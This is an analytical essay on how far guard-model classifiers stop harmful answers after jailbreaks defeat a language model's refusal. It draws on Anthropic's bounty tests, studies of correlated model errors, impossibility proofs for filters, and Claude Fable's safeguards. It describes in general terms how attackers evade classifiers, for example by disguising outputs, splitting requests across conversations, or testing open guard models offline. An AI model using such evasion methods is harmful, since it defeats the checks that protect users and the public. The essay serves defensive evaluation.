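A guard model matters most when a jailbreak has already got the base model to write something that its developer trained it to refuse. The case for expecting the guard model to hold at that point has four premises:

1. A jailbreak works by changing what the base model is disposed to write.
2. The attack succeeds only if harmful content appears in the answer.
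3. The guard model judges the answer and has no instruction to help the user.
4. The guard model's weights and training differ from the base model's, so the two err on different texts.

Each of the four premises is only partly true. If all were fully true, an attacker would need one prompt that defeats two quite different decisions. The weakest premise is that the two models make different errors, and the protection the guard model adds depends largely on how far that premise holds.

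### How refusals fail

A base model uses the same components to refuse a request as to answer it, choosing each token from a probability distribution. Safety training makes a refusal more probable after a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes an answer more probable again.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations for why such prompts exist. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can put these aims in conflict. The second is "mismatched generalization". A model learns its general abilities from a vast range of text, but safety training covers a much narrower range. If a request depends on an ability that safety training didn't cover, the model may answer with no tendency to refuse.

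Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful prompts that they took or adapted from the developers' own safety testing. Without an attack, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 and Claude none. For every prompt, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. The researchers also altered two of the attacks so that the prompt no longer set the model's aims against each other. On GPT-4, one attack's successes then fell from seven prompts to two, and the other's from eight to none. This is good evidence for competing objectives, although the researchers couldn't inspect how either company had trained its model.

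Those success rates are out of date, but researchers still use the explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalization from attacks that a model resists individually but not in combination. Larger models still have the problem because safety training must cover more abilities. Some of the 2023 attacks worked on GPT-4 but failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo only because the weaker model couldn't understand them.

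Some successful attacks, however, do not overcome a refusal. Sharma and colleagues sampled prompts from people whom Anthropic had paid to find jailbreaks. A version of Claude without safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to about 16% of them, and the safety-trained version to about 14%, so refusals evidently prevented very little here. The researchers suspect that the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards, so that even a model that did not refuse often did not give the harmful information.

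The premise about changing the model's disposition is therefore too strong. But the argument still holds with the weaker premise that the attack acts on the base model and can reach the guard model only through text.

### What the answer has to contain

An attacker can make a prompt look harmless, but the answer has to be useful to him. If he wants a procedure, the answer must contain the steps, so checking the output has an advantage over checking the prompt.

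A classifier may not recognise the steps without the prompt, though, so Anthropic replaced its older pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and output together. Cunningham and colleagues report that the exchange classifier had roughly half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as the pair, although its rate is based on only two vulnerabilities.

Disguising an answer also makes it less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model got 74.2% right under normal conditions, and 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that obscure the output. An attacker who can't check the science would have little reason to trust such answers. However, the gap between 32.3% and 49% suggests that attackers who keep searching will find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

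The premise fails altogether when harmless parts add up to a harmful whole. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out that a user can collect the parts in separate conversations and then combine them. An exchange classifier doesn't help, because no single exchange contains the harm. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, by controlling who may use the model and monitoring what each user does over time.

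This method requires the attacker to know which parts he needs and how they fit together. Sharma and colleagues are mainly concerned about people without that knowledge, who would need reliable and detailed answers to most of the questions in a long process. The guard model is therefore most likely to miss attacks by experts, who need the assistant's help least.

### Judging instead of helping

A base model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse. Wei and colleagues call this conflict "competing objectives" and identify it as one of two causes of refusal failure. It is mostly absent in a guard model, which has no request to satisfy. The bank's guard model has a training loss that depends on whether its verdict is right, so following an instruction in the text it checks does not lower that loss. Wording that gets the base model to help is just more text for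 the guard model to classify.

But most guard models are language models too, and they read text that an attacker has influenced. In Young's tests, two guard models sometimes answered a harmful request instead of giving a verdict, so their training as classifiers had not fully suppressed their tendency to answer requests. A guard model that outputs only a number, such as an encoder with sigmoid scores, can't fail this way, though an attacker may still find text that lowers the number.

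How easily an attacker can mislead a guard model depends on what it reads. To mislead an output classifier, he must get the base model to produce text that is useful to him but looks acceptable to the classifier. An exchange classifier also reads the attacker's own words, which provide context for recognising a disguised answer but give him a direct way to influence the verdict. Anthropic's tests suggest that the added context helps more than this exposure hurts. An operator could also run an output classifier alongside the exchange classifier to get the benefits of both, an arrangement that Cunningham and colleagues mention but didn't test.

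Mismatched generalization affects guard models as well, because their labelled examples cover far less than their pretraining. But their developers have more freedom to decide how to handle unfamiliar text. A base model would be useless if it refused every unusual request, whereas a guard model can block text because it can't interpret it. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to stop prompts that ask for an answer nobody could understand without the prompt. The classifier doesn't have to work out what the answer would mean, but it will sometimes block programmers or puzzle enthusiasts who have a legitimate reason for asking.

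Wei and colleagues raise the more general objection that a weaker filter may fail to recognise what a stronger model can write. They therefore argue for "safety-capability parity", the principle that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A mismatch is a serious problem when the harmful content is hidden in prose that looks ordinary and readable.

A guard model doesn't always need to be as capable as the model it checks, since recognising a weapon recipe takes less ability than composing one. Sharma and colleagues built classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. The classifiers stopped most of the attacks in their tests, though larger classifiers did better. A probe avoids the gap in ability by using the base model's own processing of the text, but this also makes it less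 independent of that model.

### Five kinds of independence

When developers call a guard model independent, they can mean several things. The guard model may have its own weights, so a flaw in the base model's weights doesn't carry over. It may have its own training data or its own input, or it may make its own decision, which the surrounding software follows regardless of what the base model wrote. It may also have its own update schedule, so developers can change either model without changing the other.

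The table applies these distinctions to three kinds of guard.

| | Guard model fine-tuned from the base model's family | Probe on the base model's activations | Guard model built from an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own weights | Partly: a separate copy with a shared starting point | Barely: one learned weight per activation, plus a constant | Yes |
| Own training data | Only the labelled examples | Only the labelled examples | Partly: much of the web text and many safety datasets may be the same |
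| Own input | Text of the answer or exchange | The base model's internal numbers | Text of the answer or exchange |
| Own decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Own update schedule | Yes | Partly: a new base model needs a new probe | Yes, but an outside provider may change the guard model unannounced |

All three guards make their own decisions, so any of them can still block an answer after the base model fails to refuse. Persuading the base model to answer doesn't switch off the software that checks the answer.

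It also helps that a guard model can be updated separately from the base model. Zhou and colleagues keep their rules and thresholds in a configuration outside the base model, so an operator can revise the safeguards without retraining the base model, or replace the base model and keep the safeguards. After a new jailbreak becomes public, the operator can change the guard model without risking the base model's other abilities.

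Having separate weights may matter less than one would expect. In their first large test, Sharma and colleagues guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers fine-tuned from the same model, which is about as closely related as a guard model that reads text can be to its base model. On the sample of attackers' prompts, the success rate fell from about 14% with safety training alone to 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. The shared origin didn't make the guard models fail wherever the base model's refusal did. Part of the improvement came from strictness, though, because this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

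Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, using labels from a classifier they had fine-tuned from the same model. The probe's input was almost the only thing that set it apart from that classifier. Yet its errors overlapped less with those of a separate guard model than the errors of two separate guard models overlapped with each other. Giving two guards different inputs may therefore reduce their shared errors more than giving them different weights.

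This comparison doesn't show whether the probe and the refusal fail on different texts, which may depend on how the refusal failed. If the base model represents a request as harmful but the instruction to answer outweighs this, the activations should still contain information about the harm that a probe can detect. If the base model doesn't represent the request as harmful, the activations may contain little for the probe to detect. A probe should therefore work better against competing objectives than against mismatched generalization, although Cunningham and colleagues didn't separate the two in their tests.

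An unrelated model is in principle the most independent of the three, but two developers working separately can still produce models that fail on the same texts.

### How often both checks fail

For a harmful answer to reach the user, the refusal must fail and the guard model must miss the result:

P(harm gets through) = P(refusal fails) × P(guard model misses | refusal fails)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the formula uses the guard model's miss rate on answers that successful jailbreaks produce. Suppose a refusal fails on 10% of attempts, and the guard model misses 5% of the harmful texts in a public benchmark but 30% of the answers from successful jailbreaks. Then 3% of attempts get through, rather than the 0.5% that the benchmark rate would suggest.

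These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how such a gap can arise without any direct link between the two checks. Suppose half of all attempts are plain and half are disguised, and the disguise makes the harm harder for both the base model and the guard model to recognise. The table's second row gives the share of harmful answers that the guard model would miss if the base model wrote them.

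| | Plain attempts | Disguised attempts | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal fails | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Guard model misses | 3% | 33% | 18% |
| Both fail | 0.06% | 5.94% | 3% |

In each column for a single kind of attempt, the two failures are independent, so the third row is the product of the other two. For all attempts together, multiplying 10% by 18% gives 1.8%, but the true figure is 3% because the refusal fails mostly on disguised attempts, which the guard model also misses more often.

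The benchmark adds a second error if it contains too few disguised texts. If only one in 15 is disguised, the guard model's miss rate on the benchmark is 14/15 × 3% + 1/15 × 33% = 5%. An operator who multiplies this figure by the refusal's failure rate underestimates how often both checks fail, because the benchmark is too easy and because the two checks have trouble with the same texts.

In Anthropic's figures, adding the output classifier reduced successful attacks from 2% to 0.5%, which suggests that it missed roughly a quarter of the attacks that had already passed the refusal and the input classifier. An operator should ask a vendor for a conditional miss rate like this one, because a miss rate on text that no other check has screened is a poor substitute.

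Attackers can also try many times. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%. At 0.5% per attempt, it is still 39%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures and can reuse attacks that work.

However, repeated attempts also leave evidence. A guard model with a 30% miss rate flags 70% of the harmful answers that get past the refusal, so there is a 70% chance that the operator receives a flag before the first harmful answer reaches the attacker. A guard model that is too weak to stop a determined attacker can still reveal him, provided that somebody acts on the flag.

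### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the same question decades before language models. They proposed making critical systems more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority result. The calculated benefit depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before entering the experiment, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

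The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on about 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 tests. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

Contact between the students can't easily explain the result, because the initial analysis showed that the shared faults all involved versions from both universities. Some parts of the problem were difficult, and programmers working separately misunderstood them in the same way. Four of them, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but sometimes gave the wrong result at the program's limited precision.

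Proponents of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper covers one fairly small program. In it, Knight and Leveson claim that the gain from using several versions may be smaller than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that using several versions is useless.

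Knight and Leveson's 27 programs all performed the same task, while a base model writes and a guard model judges, which should reduce the overlap in their errors. But Knight and Leveson tested their programs on random inputs, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that get past both the base model's refusal and the guard model, and needs to find only a few.

The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence for systems that must almost never fail. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in a million gets past both the guard model and the base model's refusal, a developer would need about three million attempts without a failure. By then, attackers would be using prompts that the test didn't contain.

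### Language models that share mistakes

Language models also make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's, which covered 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On Hugging Face's, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

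Choosing a model from another company reduced shared errors only a little. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2.2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 6.6 points more often on the second. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on the second leaderboard. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

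*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar results for forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The three models come from different companies, so an operator can't assume that a guard model from another supplier will make independent errors.

None of this research measures guard models. Kim and colleagues' agreement rate shows how often two models choose the same wrong answer out of several, but a guard model can get a harmful text wrong in only one way, by passing it. An operator needs to know whether the guard model is wrong on the texts where the base model's refusal fails, and a test of general knowledge can't show that.

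In another experiment, closer to moderation, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and compared the results with their own ratings. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because every sensible model will differ from an odd human rating in the same direction. The same problem would affect a comparison of guard models on disputed categories like hate speech.

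In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge whether other models' written answers to test questions were correct, without seeing the solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model's true accuracy was 41% and the Llama model's was 51%.

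This suggests that a guard model from the base model's family might pass some harmful answers that one from a different family would catch. The effect is probably weaker for detecting harm than for checking facts, though. A judge model that shares a misconception about chemistry with the base model will miss errors based on it, but a guard model can identify a text as a weapon recipe without determining whether the recipe works.

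Goel and colleagues build on a standard measure of overlap called error consistency, which compares how often two classifiers are right or wrong together with how often chance would produce this:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A k of 0 means that the errors are independent, and 1 means that they always coincide. In the invented example with plain and disguised attempts, both checks succeed on 75% of attempts and both fail on 3%, so the observed agreement is 78%. The expected agreement is 0.90 × 0.82 + 0.10 × 0.18 = 75.6%, which gives a k of 0.10. Even with k this close to 0, 3% of attempts get through, compared with 1.8% if the errors were independent. When failures are rare, an operator should look at the joint failures and not rely on a summary of the overlap.

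Goel and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A better guard model will usually make fewer errors, so it is still worth having. But a larger share of its remaining errors may coincide with another model's, so adding a second strong model may help less than its accuracy suggests.

A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

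That last figure is of little use to a lawyer, who doesn't know which model is right, but a moderation system can use the equivalent because it can block an answer whenever any check flags it. The base model's refusal and a guard model already combine this way, since either alone can stop a harmful answer. Correlated errors reduce the benefit of adding a check but can't make the system miss more harm than it did before. Adding a check can, however, raise the false alarm rate. Two guard models that each wrongly flag 0.5% of acceptable answers will together wrongly flag up to 1%.

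### Limits on any filter

Two groups have proved that filters can't provide a general guarantee of safety. Glukhov and colleagues assume that a base model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer at the user's request, that the user may know how to reverse it, and that the filter doesn't know which transformation the user has in mind. They also count a transformed harmful text as harmful. Under these assumptions, they prove that a filter on the output can't separate acceptable from unacceptable texts and must either allow everything or block everything. They concede that existing models may not satisfy the first assumption, because these models make mistakes when they follow such instructions.

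Glukhov and colleagues also apply a classical theorem about computer programs, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. Strictly, this holds only for idealised computers with unlimited memory, but judging what a real program will do is also hard.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on common assumptions in cryptography, such as the existence of puzzles that nobody can solve quickly. They also prove that for every language model, there is a second model of similar speed and a definition of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. The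 result for outputs holds even if the filter also sees the prompt and runs for longer than the model, so it applies to exchange classifiers too.

These worst-case proofs show that some models and some kinds of harm defeat every filter of the type described, but not how often a guard model will miss harmful answers from an ordinary assistant. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways. They also note that filtering outputs is trivial when it is easy to tell whether a text is harmful. An explicit threat fits that condition fairly well, but their own example of a long business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients does not, because the harm comes from carrying out the plan.

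Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety. This is right if safety means a guarantee against every attack, but too strong if it means a large reduction in harmful answers, which is what most operators want. The conclusion also covers only filters without access to the model's internals. Probes have some of that access, so the proofs don't settle whether probes would succeed.

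A guard model is separate software, so anyone who runs a base model with public weights on their own computer can leave the guard out. Zhou and colleagues note that such models may lack the controls around a centrally managed service, and that access to the weights also lets people undo the safety training. A hosted service can still protect its own users with a guard model, but it can't protect anyone from a person who has the weights and wants a harmful answer.

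## What tests of guarded models have found

Two papers from Anthropic come close to measuring how often a guard model misses a harmful answer after a jailbreak has defeated the base model's refusal. Both cover a narrow range of harms, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In some tests Anthropic paid people to break the system, and in others software replayed a fixed set of jailbreaks. The two kinds of test lead to rather different conclusions about how safe a guarded model is.

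### The first bounty

Sharma and colleagues first had outsiders attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it was guarded by an input classifier and an output classifier. They used HackerOne, a company whose "bug bounty" programmes pay people to find weaknesses. Of 800 applicants, 405 received invitations. The researchers counted 183 participants as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

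The participants were all given the same ten questions about weapons and asked to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. A single leaked answer matters less to Anthropic, whose main concern is attackers without expertise.

Language models graded the results. For each question, the team collected answers from a version of Claude with no safety training and had a model list the points that a detailed answer should contain. An attack succeeded on a question if its answer earned at least half the average score of the answers from that version of Claude. A report could earn up to $15,000, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. Participants knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could also resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed, which is feedback that a real attacker without expertise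 would not have.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, though nine answered more than six. When the team required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from the low end of an estimate with a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on participants' self-reported hours, and the researchers warn that it may be too high.

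No report contained a universal jailbreak, but many partly succeeded. More than 30 got a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest question, and four did so for the hardest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the main result. But the best reports succeeded mostly by exploiting the grading, earning points for material that the researchers judged much less useful than an unguarded model's answer. Participants also had little reason to seek more than half the detail, because that was enough for payment.

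A more serious limitation is that the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a system that strict will stop many attacks even if it recognises harm badly. The bounty is good evidence that classifiers can make a universal jailbreak hard to find, but not that they can do so in a product people would want to use.

### What partial answers are worth

Sharma and colleagues also estimate how much partial answers would help an attacker. They imagine a process in which every step must succeed. A step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. They assume that an attacker as good as their best participant gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. His chance of completing N steps is then

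(0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50)^N = 0.77^N

compared with 0.95^N for somebody using an unguarded model. For ten steps, the chances are 7% and 60%. For 50 steps, the guarded chance is about 36,000 times smaller, and the paper gives a median reduction of 100,000-fold.

The larger numbers deserve little weight because the calculation treats the steps as independent and assumes the attacker can't recover from a mistake, although a real attacker could ask again. Sharma and colleagues call it an illustration for these reasons. The calculation does explain why they count universal jailbreaks instead of single leaks. A guard that often fails can still ruin an attacker's long project, as long as the attacker can't tell which answers are incomplete.

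### A fault outside the classifiers

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let text continue for up to 128 tokens after it was flagged.

Cunningham and colleagues also found during later development and testing that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system from end to end. An operator who measures only the classifier's verdicts would miss such a fault, because finding it requires checking the text that reaches the user.

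### Fixed jailbreaks, with and without classifiers

For their next test, Sharma and colleagues built classifiers that needed less compute and were much less strict. The classifiers guarded a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered only chemical weapons. The team assembled jailbreak attempts for ten questions and discarded any that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. They held out 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data.

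Without the classifiers, the base model refused 14% of the held-out attempts. With them, the system blocked over 95%. The success rate therefore fell from 86% to less than 5%, or to 4.4% according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary of the work. Assuming that the classifiers didn't cause any attempt to succeed that had failed before, the share of successful jailbreaks that also passed the classifiers is at most

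5% / 86% = 5.8%

At most about 6% of what got past the base model also got past the whole system. No single technique in the collection produced answers to all ten questions.

The 6% miss rate is for the input and output classifiers together. The output classifier alone could miss a much larger share of harmful answers without raising that figure, because the input classifier can block the prompts that would have led to those answers before the base model writes anything.

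The grading was stricter on the system than in the bounty, because an attempt succeeded if the answer covered just a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer, with at least two harmful ones. But the team used its own jailbreak collection to help choose the classifiers' thresholds, which may have made the result look slightly better. The attempts were also fixed in advance, whereas a person would have changed approach after failing.

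On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 points. Chemistry was affected far more:

| Text | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
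| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26% |

The first two figures exclude anything the base model had already refused. Most users would hardly notice these classifiers, but a research chemist might have one difficult question in four wrongly blocked. Larger classifiers that caught jailbreaks at the same rate made fewer of these errors, which suggests that the smaller ones lack the knowledge of chemistry needed to recognise a harmless question.

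### What the output classifier contributed

Sharma and colleagues do not report how often attacks succeed against a system guarded only by an output classifier. The closest figure comes from the strict prototype, whose output classifier missed roughly a quarter of the attacks that had passed the other two checks.

The output classifiers in the later test also caught a higher share of the held-out jailbreaks than of the familiar ones, which is surprising because classifiers usually do worse on unfamiliar material. The researchers offer two explanations. The techniques were new to the input classifier, but the answers they produced weren't necessarily a new kind of text. Some held-out jailbreaks also made the base model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

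The first explanation supports the argument that an attacker can vary a prompt more freely than a useful answer. The second is less reassuring, because an output classifier that benefits from clumsy answers will lose some of its advantage when somebody finds a jailbreak that leaves the base model's abilities intact.

An output classifier can also flag an answer after the user has already read harmful text. In a further check on 10,000 answers, the system blocked 96.7% when it judged each answer as a whole, leaving 330. The researchers then took the answers stopped by the output classifier and kept only the text that a user watching the answer appear would have read before the classifier's score first crossed the threshold. A language model judged 117 of these fragments harmful. Counting them as failures raises the total to 447, or 4.5%, so scoring complete answers missed about a quarter of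 the failures.

The output classifier was also remarkably cheap. In the traffic behind the estimate of 23.7% extra compute for the two classifiers, the average exchange had 19,323 tokens of input and only 607 of output. Both classifiers came from the same small model, so the output classifier's share of the added compute was about

607 / (19,323 + 607) = 3%

That is roughly 0.7 of the 23.7 percentage points. An operator whose users paste in long documents could add a check on the answer alone with very little extra computation. An exchange classifier loses much of this saving because it has to process the documents too.

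### Four systems compared

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues tested four successive systems on the full range of weapons. They gave red-teamers eight questions and offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five questions with at least half the unguarded score. Because red-teamers tested some systems more than others, they divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of red-teamers' queries.

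| System | Base model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Refusals on live traffic | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
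| Final system, with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest design got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail it gave when unguarded, and red-teamers reported needing 27 hours on average to find them. Testers found one such attack on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, testers found no such attacks on the final system in more than 1,700 hours. Its only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

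Anthropic's later summary also mentions one universal jailbreak from a bounty on the first generation of classifiers. The 2025 paper's finding of no universal jailbreak therefore applies only to one strict prototype and one group of participants. The same basic design did have universal jailbreaks when it used settings that customers could tolerate.

The final system's vulnerability rate is based on a single discovery, so it is weak evidence of steady progress. If that system had been exactly as weak as the oldest one, its 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and red-teamers would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, or 0.0081 per thousand, which is less than half the oldest system's rate. This combined rate is better evidence of an improvement,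 though it can't show which of the three is strongest.

The systems also guarded different base models, which further weakens the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much for the first two systems, because the classifiers largely determined the results in the earlier paper. That paper offers some support for their view, since safety training alone prevented very few of the attacks. But Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 may differ in how readily they refuse and in how much useful detail their answers retain under a jailbreak. A fair test would use the same base model with each set of classifiers.

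Anthropic also changed the rules before testing the cascade. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward, gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria, and paid relatively more for attacks that worked on every question. These changes probably made the later tests harder for the classifiers to pass, so the newer systems may have improved more than a comparison of the rates shows.

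The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% of live traffic that the older design refused when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in needless refusals because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The final system also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade. The 0.05% includes every flagged query, harmful or not, although Anthropic's summary describes it as refusals of harmless queries. The saving in compute is much clearer, as Anthropic puts the final system's total overhead at roughly 1% on traffic to Opus 4.

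### Experts outside the bounty

Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade. They say the work took substantial effort and automated tools, but don't give a number of hours. Within the bounty, no single attack on the cascade had elicited answers to every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's.

This is probably the most important result in either paper for anyone worried about capable attackers. The cascade had one of the lower vulnerability rates in the table after 569,000 queries, but people with more skill and better tools still broke it. Testers found no universal jailbreaks for the final system, but they made about a third as many queries, so an operator should assume that such jailbreaks exist.

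A fixed collection of attacks can make a guard look even stronger, because the recorded attackers can't react to a block. A probe alone let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed in a test on about 7,000 exchanges recorded during earlier red-teaming. The test was reasonably fair, since the exchanges came from people whose attempts hadn't been used to train any classifier. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely on synthetic tests may fit their classifiers to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular attacks by people as well.

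The bounties leave out a real operator's ability to cut off accounts. Participants could continue after being blocked many times, and they found about one high-risk vulnerability per 53,000 queries in the oldest design. On a live service, an account that repeatedly triggered the classifiers could lose access long before making that many queries. This advantage disappears if the attacker spreads the queries over many accounts.

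Anthropic, which has an interest in the outcome, ran or commissioned most of this testing, but it also let outside groups attack the classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the companies Haize Labs and Grey Swan worked on early prototypes. The UK institute, its American counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI tested later versions. Neither paper gives separate vulnerability rates for these groups, so their results can't be used to check the numbers independently.

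The independent evidence on open guard models is less encouraging. All ten in Young's tests did worse on newly written deceptive prompts. The results aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because those prompts covered many kinds of harm and went straight to the guard models, with no base model in between. Open guard models also have an inherent disadvantage against a determined attacker, who can download one and test attacks on it indefinitely without anyone seeing what it flags.

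Anthropic's miss rates are therefore not a good guide to guard models in general. Its classifiers cover one family of dangers, and the company retrains them as it discovers new attacks. A bank that installs an open guard model with its default settings is using a different kind of system.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos come close to a test of a guard model in ordinary use, because they share the same weights but Fable has additional safeguards. Anthropic's system card for version 5, published in June 2026, confirms that these safeguards are classifiers. They check for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and work on building frontier AI systems.

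For cybersecurity, the design puts a probe in front of a separate language model, following the final system in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Anthropic's apps pass flagged requests to a less capable model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Developers using the Messages API get a blocked response by default and have to set up a fallback themselves.

Anthropic tested the cyber classifiers on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 managed to run code of its choice on more than half of the 41 flaws. Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%). Because the base model would attempt these tasks, nearly all of the blocking came from the classifiers.

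Even so, the test was easy in one respect, because nobody had disguised the task. The flags came after an average of 27 turns, and the percentage doesn't show how much the model had accomplished by then. A flag also doesn't end all assistance, because the user may still reach the fallback model, Opus 4.8. With its safeguards off, Opus 4.8 scored about half as many points on the benchmark as Mythos 5, so it is fairly capable, though its own restrictions would still apply.

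Anthropic concludes that deliberately breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", citing a bug bounty, its own red-teaming and testing by the UK AI Security Institute. This also seems true of the earlier bounties, where persistent attackers found a few serious weaknesses over hundreds of thousands of queries.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a wide safety margin in biology, blocking almost all biology queries, because it wanted to release the model before it had a more precise classifier. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

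People who ask about their lab results or study biology at school should now get an answer from Fable far more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research. The company checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use requests (those with both peaceful and dangerous uses). The 85% figure measures convenience rather than safety, since Anthropic gives no before-and-after figure for jailbreaks.

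According to the newsletter Natural20, Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions across all subjects involved a fallback. This isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of queries refused in Cunningham and colleagues' test, because a session may contain many queries. At 0.05% per query, a session of 20 queries would have about a 1% chance of at least one refusal. Fable's classifiers also cover more subjects, and a flag often leads to a switch of model instead of a refusal.

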